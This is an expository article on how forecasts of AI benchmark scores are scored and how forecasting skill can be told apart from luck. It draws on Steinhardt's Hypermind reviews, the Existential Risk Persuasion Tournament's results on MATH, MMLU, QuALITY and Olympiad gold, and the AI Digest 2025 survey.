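# Whether forecasting skill at predicting AI benchmark results varies across forecasters

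## How predictions of benchmark results are scored, and how skill is told apart from luck

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The tasks may be mathematics problems, programming exercises or exam questions, and the result is usually the percentage that the system gets right. People have tried to predict these results for some years. Forecasting tournaments have asked volunteers, AI researchers and people with good records at forecasting politics to predict the next year's scores, and more recently researchers have asked language models to do the same. Good predictions could help a government prepare for a capability before it arrives, or help a hospital or a school judge whether a system suits its purpose without paying to run it on every case. Deciding whose predictions to rely on requires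 knowing whether forecasters differ in skill or only in luck.

Forecasters make four kinds of predictions about benchmark results. Tournaments usually ask for the highest score that any AI system will have reached on a benchmark by a given date. A forecaster can instead predict the score of one named system on a test it has not yet been run on. A third kind of prediction is about a system's answer to a single question. In AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a contest that a Stanford laboratory runs at a large machine-learning conference, entrants submit a program that states the probability that a given system will get a given question right, without running the system. Finally, some forecasters predict the outcome of an experiment, such as which of two training methods will produce the higher benchmark score.

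For measuring skill, how much evidence each task supplies matters more than its subject. A year yields perhaps a dozen good questions about top scores, and most of their answers depend on the overall pace of AI progress, while there are thousands of single items to predict.

### Scoring a probability

Many questions about benchmarks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the top score on a test will pass 80% by 31 December. The forecaster answers with a probability. The published outcome then settles, or resolves, the question, and the probability is scored against that outcome.

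The most common measure is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* because he wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging. The score is (q − x)², averaged over all the questions, where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that the top benchmark score will pass 80% gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) treat 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast in *ForecastBench*, a running test of how well AI systems and people predict real events. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2. Scores in some older papers therefore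 have to be halved before they can be compared with recent ones.

The squaring has a purpose. If the event's true probability is p, the forecaster's expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

No forecaster can change the first term. The second is zero only when the forecaster states the true probability, so forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious both worsen the score on average. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

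The log score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. The same 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the top score passes the mark and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. The Brier and log scores mostly agree in the middle of the probability range but diverge at the extremes. If two forecasters gave 1% and 0.1% to an event that then happened, their Brier scores would be nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores would be −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a football prediction contest at the University of York that switched to log scores, after which some players staked everything near the end and finished on minus infinity.

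When a question has more than two possible answers, as when an organiser divides the range of possible top scores into bands, the Brier score can give a worse score to the forecaster who gave the correct answer a higher probability. In MacKay's example, a match can end in a win, a draw or a loss. One player gives these 55%, 45% and 0%, another gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, and the match ends in a win. The first player gets a slightly worse Brier score (0.20 against 0.19), because the score also depends on how each player spread the remaining probability over the outcomes that did not happen. The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened.

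Both measures combine several qualities of a forecast, including calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 30% of the events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. To check calibration, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins and compares each bin's average probability with its observed frequency. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time. AIMS uses ten bins and averages the gaps between probability and frequency, weighting each bin by the number of responses in it.

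A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be nearly useless. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This observer looks poorly calibrated, because 20% of the favourites win rather than the predicted 10%. But the observer has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, and a much better log score.

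### Baselines and aggregates

A Brier score of 0.15 might be good or poor, depending on the questions, so analysts compare it with the score of a baseline forecast made by a simple rule. In Brier's worked example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. For benchmarks, the obvious rules are "no change" and "the trend continues". The no-change rule is easy to beat on any test where companies are improving month by month. The trend rule is harder to beat, and a forecaster who cannot beat it has added nothing to what extending the trend line would predict. Many people fail to beat even the simplest baseline. In the York contest, MacKay found that about half of the fifteen to twenty leading players did worse than someone giving equal chances to win, draw and loss.

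The comparison can be expressed as the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, did this for ForecastBench in the autumn of 2025. Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, scored 0.081, and the best language model then on the leaderboard scored 0.101. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the superforecasters removed 68% of the baseline's error and the model removed 60%. Taking the square root also makes Brier scores easier to interpret. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain that a person would score 0.086 by always being 29 percentage points from the outcome, saying 71% for things that happen and 29% for things that do not. A score of 0.103 corresponds to 32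 points. Differences that look tiny in Brier units are therefore modest, though not negligible. The square root is useful only for interpreting scores, because MacKay warns that a curved function of a proper score is generally no longer proper, so paying forecasters by it could tempt them to misreport.

Raw scores are not comparable when forecasters answer different questions. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the coin tosses, scoring 0.15 on them instead of 0.25, averages about 0.10 and looks better. Someone who picks only easy questions can look better still. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for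 the question's difficulty, which it estimates from prediction markets or from other forecasters' results. MacKay thinks scores from different tournaments cannot be compared fairly.

Another standard point of reference is the aggregate forecast, the median or mean of many people's forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 50% and another says 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, while the mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it does not happen, they score 0.25 and 0.81, which average 0.53, while the mean forecast scores 0.49. The mean forecast improves on the average score by 0.04 in both cases, and this gain always equals the variance of the individual forecasts. The median has no such guarantee, though it usually does well. An aggregate therefore has an advantage over its own members, so comparing one individual with the median of forty experts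 is not an equal test of skill. If all forty experts underrate the pace of progress, however, their median will too, because aggregation cannot remove an error that everybody shares.

### Percentage points and log-odds

When a forecaster predicts the score itself, the natural measure of error is the distance between the predicted and actual percentages. This measure is misleading near 0% and 100%. For example, one forecaster predicts a top score of 50% on a 1,000-item benchmark and the actual top score is 54%. Another predicts 94% and the actual top score is 98%. Both missed by four percentage points. In the first case, the best system made 460 mistakes instead of the predicted 500, or 8% fewer. In the second, it made 20 instead of the predicted 60, or two thirds fewer, which is a much larger change in a system.

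Log-odds allow a fairer comparison between a miss from 50% to 54% and one from 94% to 98%. The log-odds of a score y, written as a fraction, is ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, while 10% and 1% have −2.2 and −4.6. On this scale the first miss is 0.16 and the second is 1.14, seven times as large. Differences near 0% are also larger in log-odds, so a rise from 1% to 4% on a hard new test is 1.4, though it might look like negligible progress in percentages.

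The log-odds scale also suits the way scores tend to grow. On many benchmarks the top score climbs slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears the ceiling. If the curve is logistic, the standard S-shape, it becomes a straight line in log-odds, and misjudging the pace of progress by a given amount produces the same size of error whatever the current score. A forecaster who underestimates a year's progress by one unit of log-odds will predict 50% where the outcome is 73%, and 95% where the outcome is 98%. The first error is 23 percentage points and the second is 3, though both come from the same misjudgment of the pace of progress.

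Log-odds have limits. They are infinite at exactly 0% and 100%. On a 50-item test, the difference between 96% and 98% is one question, which could be luck. Many benchmarks also contain some items with wrong answer keys, so the highest score a model can get by answering correctly is below 100%, and anything above that reflects agreement with the errors.

### Skill and noise

Someone will have the best score even if all the forecasters are equally good. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) separates a tournament score into three parts: randomness in the events, which is common to all contestants; the forecaster's own squared error in judging probabilities; and chance. Only the squared error reflects skill, and it is small. MacKay gives the sizes for an event with a true probability of 50%. A forecaster who is ten percentage points off has an expected penalty of 0.01 per question,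 while luck moves their score by about 0.1 per question. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes 100 questions to reduce the effect of luck to the size of the penalty. Even then, this forecaster beats a perfect one about 16% of the time.

Scores are noisy because errors are squared. A probability that is off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score on average, whereas the outcome can change the score by much more. When two people answer the same N questions and their probabilities typically differ by δ, the chance variation in the gap between their average scores is at most about δ/√N. With δ = 0.1 and N = 100, that is 0.01, and a gap has to exceed 0.02 before luck is an unlikely explanation. MacKay won the 2010 York contest, which covered 64 World Cup matches, by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck.

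For a whole field of forecasters, psychologists have a convenient summary, borrowed from the theory of mental tests. Treat each person's observed average as true skill plus noise. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of true skill across forecasters, and e the noise in one person's score on one question, after subtracting whatever made the question easy or hard for everybody. Over m independent questions the noise variance falls to e²/m, and the reliability of the ranking is

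R = s² / (s² + e²/m).

R is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects lasting skill. It ranges from 0, when the differences between forecasters' scores are all luck, to 1, when they are all skill. Multiplying a forecaster's observed advantage over the average by R gives the best simple estimate of their true advantage.

As an invented example, let s = 0.02 in Brier units, about the gap between the superforecasters and the best model on ForecastBench, and let e = 0.15, the noise for someone whose probabilities are about 15 percentage points from the field's on nearly even questions. Then e²/s² = 56.25 and R = m/(m + 56.25). Reliability is 0.15 with 10 questions, 0.5 with about 56, and 0.8 with 225. A person who finishes 0.04 better than average after 56 questions probably owes 0.02 of that lead to luck.

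In practice, s and e vary a great deal with the forecasters and the questions. Analysts can estimate R directly by splitting each person's questions at random into two halves and correlating the two sets of scores. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.75 for 515 participants in the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, with about 21 questions in each half. The formula then gives an e²/s² of about 7, so these forecasters were far easier to tell apart than the invented ones. A panel of hand-picked experts may have a smaller s, because it may lack the very poor forecasters who increase s in a tournament open to thousands of volunteers.

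Bowen (2022), in *Bayesian ranking and selection*, considers an organiser who picks the top 2% of a field after one season. If R is close to zero, because the forecasters are about equally talented and their scores differ almost entirely by chance, 98% of those chosen do not belong to the true top 2%. The actual superforecasters kept their accuracy in later seasons, so this does not describe them. Bowen recommends publishing a range of plausible ranks for each person, such as "between 10th and 50th, with 80% confidence", and selecting only those whose whole range lies inside the target group. This is most useful in short contests with many entrants. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of 200 people competing over ten questions, where the top three places may owe as much to luck as to skill.

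### Shared error

The formula for R assumes that questions are independent, but questions about AI progress are not. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether a stock market index reaches a record high, which is unrelated to whether Spain wins the next World Cup but strongly related to whether the United States enters a recession. Questions about five benchmarks at the end of the same year are also related, because a new training method or a larger generation of models tends to raise all five scores.

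Suppose the noise in a forecaster's scores has the same correlation r between any two questions. The variance of the average is then (e²/m)(1 + (m − 1)r) instead of e²/m, and the m questions carry as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of questions. At r = 0.5, five questions are worth 1.7 and twenty are worth 1.9. However many the organiser adds, the total never exceeds 1/r, which is 2. The table applies this to the invented forecasters above, with the resulting reliability in brackets.

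| Questions asked | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (0.08) | 3.6 (0.06) | 1.7 (0.03) |
| 20 | 20 (0.26) | 6.9 (0.11) | 1.9 (0.03) |
| 100 | 100 (0.64) | 9.2 (0.14) | 2.0 (0.03) |
| 225 | 225 (0.80) | 9.6 (0.15) | 2.0 (0.03) |

Even a correlation of 0.1, too weak for most people to notice in a scatter plot, caps the effective number of questions at ten, so 225 questions provide no more information than ten independent ones.

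If all forecasters underestimate the pace of progress by the same amount, their scores suffer about equally and the ranking stays the same. If they disagree about the pace, whether progress turns out fast or slow that year decides most of the questions in favour of one side. For example, an optimist might give each of twenty benchmarks a 70% chance of passing some threshold, while a pessimist gives each 40%. If the true probability is 55% each time, both are fifteen points off and equally skilled. With twenty independent questions, the gap between their average Brier scores would usually be under 0.07, in either direction. If the benchmarks all pass or all fail together, the optimist wins by 0.27 in a fast year and loses by 0.33 in a slow one. The gaps would be the same with two hundred benchmarks. An analyst who assumed the questions were independent would find the result overwhelmingly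 significant, even though a single event with a 55% chance had decided it.

In a year of fast progress the optimists top every ranking, and one year cannot show whether they are skilled. They may have excellent reasons to expect fast progress, and getting the pace right is arguably the most valuable thing a forecaster of AI can do. But a person who expects fast progress out of temperament gets the same score. Aldous saw this in simulations where half the contestants leaned high and half leaned low. When events fell further to one side than expected by chance, some of the biased contestants beat more accurate ones. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about language models, using an election as the example. A system that assumes one party will win, and bases all its other forecasts on that, has a good chance of finishing first and an equally good chance of failing badly. A system that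 averages over both results can expect a better score but will rarely finish first.

Organisers can make things worse by asking several closely related questions. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that replacing one event with two perfectly correlated copies raises its weight in every forecaster's score. A tournament comes close to doing this when it asks whether the top score on one mathematics test will pass 60%, 70% and 80%.

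Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, changing the date of the forecasts as well as the date of resolution. Otherwise, every period will include the same surprise. At r = 0.5, five years of twenty questions each provide as much information as between nine and ten independent questions, if the years are independent of one another. They provide less if progress is fast in all five years. The Good Judgment Project data suggest how much the period matters. The correlation of 0.75 came from halves that covered the same seasons, so an outlook that happened to suit those years would have raised scores on both. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 between one season and the next. Those figures compare ranks, not scores, so the change of season may not explain the whole drop.

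With only one year of data, an analyst can still test whether a forecaster knew *which* benchmarks would move most by subtracting that forecaster's average lean, high or low. This removes much of the shared error, but also any real insight the forecaster had into the pace of progress.

### Groups, individuals and AI models

Asking whether forecasters differ can mean comparing groups, individuals or AI models, and evidence from one comparison does not apply to the others.

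Skill is easiest to measure for groups, because averaging over forty superforecasters and forty domain experts (people chosen for their knowledge of AI, not for a forecasting record) cancels individual quirks. Group results are also the easiest to misread, because averaging over people doesn't make up for having few questions. If the experts generally expect faster progress than the superforecasters, a year of fast progress gives them an advantage, however many people are in each group. A gap between groups is also a poor guide to the skill of individual members. If two groups' true skill differs by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group, a random member of the better group is more skilled than a random member of the worse one only about 64% of the time, so choosing a forecaster by group membership would be a weak method.

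Claims about individual forecasters need the most data. Each person has only their own answers, busy people answer few questions, and in a field of several hundred, some people will score extremely well by luck. The reliability formula matters most for individuals, and an organiser learns least about them from a single year of correlated benchmark questions.

A researcher can put thousands of questions to an AI model and repeat the exercise a week later with much the same forecaster, so noise per question matters less than it does for people. ForecastBench still lists a new model only after about 50 days of forecasts, because Bastani and colleagues found that earlier estimates were unreliable. A researcher who tests dozens of models and reports the best one has selected partly for luck, just as a tournament does. A model's apparent skill may also come from forecasts it was given. Bastani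 and colleagues found that when GPT-4.5's instructions included the current prediction-market price, its forecasts correlated with that price at 0.994. A question that resolved before a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, tests memory rather than foresight. Even the stated cutoff is not entirely reliable. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 to name the day of a presidential meeting in mid-November, though they allow that it could have guessed.

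## The 2022 tournament: superforecasters and AI experts on MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the top scores on four AI benchmarks. Two were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that his research group had released, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and how well image classifiers withstand pictures altered to fool them. Professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays them for accurate probabilities, predicted the scores for 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

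Steinhardt (2022) reviewed the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. The forecasters had predicted top scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. The actual top scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the tails of the forecast distributions. The top MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters began. They expected its log-odds to rise by 0.67, but the increase was 2.61, nearly four times as large. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, while resistance to altered pictures improved more slowly.

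Timing made the forecasters' error on MATH look worse. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text, and Google released the result on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the top score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high and scored well instead of terribly. The forecasters still badly underestimated what was possible within a year.

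Hypermind's software also contributed to the misses, because it limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit alone had put the MMLU result outside his 90% interval. He thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Forecasters had some reason to expect jumps. A reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that the top score on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release.

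Steinhardt suspected that AI researchers would have done even worse. He had been surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than the typical machine-learning researcher. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because models were so far from solving it. He was guessing, since researchers had not registered forecasts that could be scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, but the first year's data cannot support that claim about the experts. It also recommends tracking the calibration of researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately, which the contest had not done.

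### Steinhardt's second review

A year later Steinhardt changed his mind about the experts. By June 2023 the top scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he compared five sets of forecasts from the second half of 2022: his own, the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus, Hypermind's, and those of the AI experts and the superforecasters in the new Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the experts, the superforecasters and Hypermind.

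Steinhardt's own forecasts held up well. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. He had also published his reasoning, which provides slightly more evidence of skill than the two results alone. In 2022 he had called Hypermind's median of 72.5% for MMLU too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, should already give about 74%. For MATH, he had listed the improvements he thought likely and the size of each, and most of them happened, though he had forgotten that later models would train on more data as well as being larger. His record looks more like knowledge of the field than luck, although he assessed it himself.

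The lower half of his ranking was based on weaker evidence. Tournament participants had forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024 in place of actual results. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentiles were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. Both groups therefore looked overconfident, the superforecasters more so. The experts' median for MATH was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's, but their 95th percentile was lower, at 95% compared with his 97.5%. Barnett (2021), in *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, had asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by the end of 2024, and that question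 resolved at 94.8%.

Steinhardt offered two reasons why experts now looked better than he had expected. Experts who agree to register a forecast may be more accurate than those who don't. The experts had also put proper effort into their forecasts, with some money at stake, whereas his earlier impression came from hallway conversations.

Some differences in accuracy had little to do with judgment. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament commented that he had withdrawn from the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Another commenter noted that GPT-4 had since reached 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. Readers disagreed about whether that should count, and a forecaster who was right about the technology could still score badly because of such rules.

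### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The economist Ezra Karger runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments produced the first superforecasters. The tournament was mainly about the risk of global catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the institute wrote that it also wanted to measure, over the coming decades, how accuracy on questions about 2024 relates to accuracy on questions about 2030 and 2050. The questions about 2024 included some on AI benchmark scores.

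The tournament had 169 participants. The institute and Bridget Williams report 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but some other accounts swap the two numbers. The experts worked on different risks, so only some of them knew about AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that only about ten were nuclear specialists.

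Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and revision. On numerical questions such as benchmark scores, each person gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) describes prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the answers were known. Accuracy prizes can't reward a correct prediction of extinction, because no one would be alive to collect them, so the institute also paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

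Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side's arguments in the debates materially changed the other's views over four months. Participants complained about slow comment threads and the number of questions. According to figures quoted by a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

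The tournament also used the label "expert" loosely. The organisers chose experts by publications and work history, and someone can publish on AI risk without ever having trained a model. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster. McCluskey said he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts in his group, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. The groups also differed in outlook. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists expect AI to advance quickly.

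### The four AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions were about AI results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. The last column is the difference in log score, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'.

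| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' lead in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 1.24 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.77 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.32 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 1.04 |

An average lead of 1.04 means the experts typically gave the outcome 2.8 times the probability the superforecasters did. That is a very large gap for a forecasting tournament.

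Neither group did well, however. For the three benchmarks, these percentages are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, the outcome is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the forecast, so this chance should average 50% over many questions. Over these three benchmarks it averaged 30.0% for the experts and 12.2% for the superforecasters. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, although some participants had seen earlier forecasts fall short. One cited Steinhardt's first review, in which the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, as a reason not to underestimate progress again.

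The experts gave the MATH result a probability of 21.4%, but their 95th percentile forecast was a score of 95%. These figures are hard to reconcile if the top score was 94.8%, as on Metaculus, because a score that high should have had a probability of little more than 5%. The tournament may have counted a lower score under its own rules. Or the institute may have averaged the individual probabilities, which would let a few very optimistic experts raise the figure a lot. If it did average them, the gap of 1.04 describes the two groups' pooled views and could differ considerably from the gap between a typical expert and a typical superforecaster.

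The gap is stronger evidence about skill the more independent the four results were. The experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, so an observer who began with no preference would put the odds at 65 to 1 that the experts' picture of AI was better. But benchmark results tend to move together, and MATH and the Olympiad both test contest mathematics. If all four results had a single cause, that AI advanced faster than most people expected, they count as roughly one observation, and the odds are only about 3 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5 between questions, four of them provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

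The forecasts also suggest that the two groups disagreed about the pace of progress. Both gave the highest probability to the QuALITY result and the lowest to Olympiad gold, and they differed only on the order of MATH and MMLU, which were close together. The experts expected faster progress but showed little special insight into which results would come first.

The comparison also uses the actual results as the thresholds on the three benchmarks, which favours the more optimistic group when progress turns out to be fast. Someone who was certain in 2022 that AI would soon get 100% on everything would have given a probability of 1 to reaching each threshold and beaten everyone on this measure. A proper score over the whole distribution would penalise that forecast for overshooting.

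If none of the four results had happened, the superforecasters would have led instead, by a smaller average margin of 0.19. Assuming all four results were equally likely, the experts' probabilities were the better forecasts if each result had more than about a 16% chance. Someone looking at AI in October 2022 could reasonably have put the chance higher than that, particularly after Minerva. I would not infer that it was higher from the outcome alone, since events with a 10% chance do happen.

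Minerva's result also makes it harder to attribute differences between the groups to judgment. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt thought the experts might have done better in that stage simply because they had heard of the result before the deadline. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later. Forecasters who follow the field are more likely to know the latest result, but an organiser could remove that advantage by giving everyone the current scores.

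### Why the groups came out level overall

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

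This is compatible with a large gap on AI because 34 of the 38 questions covered other subjects, such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. If every question counts equally, a lead of one standard deviation on the four AI questions raises the overall average by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.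 Two examples can't establish a general rule, but specialists who are optimistic about their own field would produce exactly this pattern even if they were no better or worse at forecasting than anyone else.

The gap between participants and the public was far larger. The institute gave some of the questions to a sample of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. People do differ in accuracy, but the selection of the tournament's two groups had already excluded most weak forecasters. Effort must explain part of the gap, since the graduates filled in a survey while the participants had months to read and argue. Familiarity with probabilities probably explains more of it. When the institute asked the public about human extinction in odds instead of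 percentages, the estimates fell by six orders of magnitude.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change does well on both. It would have done badly on MATH, where the top score was about 50% in the summer of 2022. The result is a fair criticism of the forecasters' performance across all the questions, but it does not show that a simple rule would have beaten them on the AI questions.

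Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. An organiser would therefore have gained far more by pooling forecasts than by choosing between superforecasters and experts. There was only weak evidence that even the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend. Pooling could not have helped much on the AI questions, because nearly everyone's forecasts were too low.

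### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of various risks and found correlations that were all close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust, because those views differed widely. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

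The result is more convincing evidence against a strong link between accuracy and views on risk than against a modest one. Because the accuracy scores are noisy, the expected correlation with them is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of their reliability. If reliability were 0.2, which is possible with 38 partly correlated questions, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.13. With 169 participants, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a link of that size could go undetected.

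Forecasting accuracy may also reveal little about which side is right about catastrophe, because their disagreement depends only slightly on the next few years. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a later project with 22 people, in which those worried about AI gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.1%. The organisers searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two sides together, but the best one would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point on average. Both sides already expected very powerful AI by 2100 (88% and 90%), so learning that benchmark scores had risen quickly would not settle their disagreement.

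More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but they may add little evidence about skill at predicting benchmarks. Astral Codex Ten quotes the institute's finding that the two groups barely differed in their 2030 forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so those results can't show much about which group forecasts better. The groups differed more on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level ability across most tasks) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The experts' log score on that question will be 2.2 higher than the superforecasters' if it happens and 0.08 lower if it does not.

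## The AI Digest survey: 421 people forecasting benchmark scores for the end of 2025

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament looked two years ahead, and both groups expected too little progress. At the end of 2024, a larger group predicted the next year's scores, and its median came much closer. AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers on AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after they filtered the data.

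The organisers recruited volunteers through Twitter, a mailing list and their own contacts. According to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, about 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters put the chance of extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction, above 10%. These views are common among people who work on AI safety and rare elsewhere, so the survey is a poor guide to how well AI researchers in general would have done.

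The survey had eleven questions, all optional. Five asked for the best score on a benchmark by 31 December 2025. Four asked whether OpenAI would raise its published rating of the danger from its models in four areas, one asked about AI companies' revenue, and one asked how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

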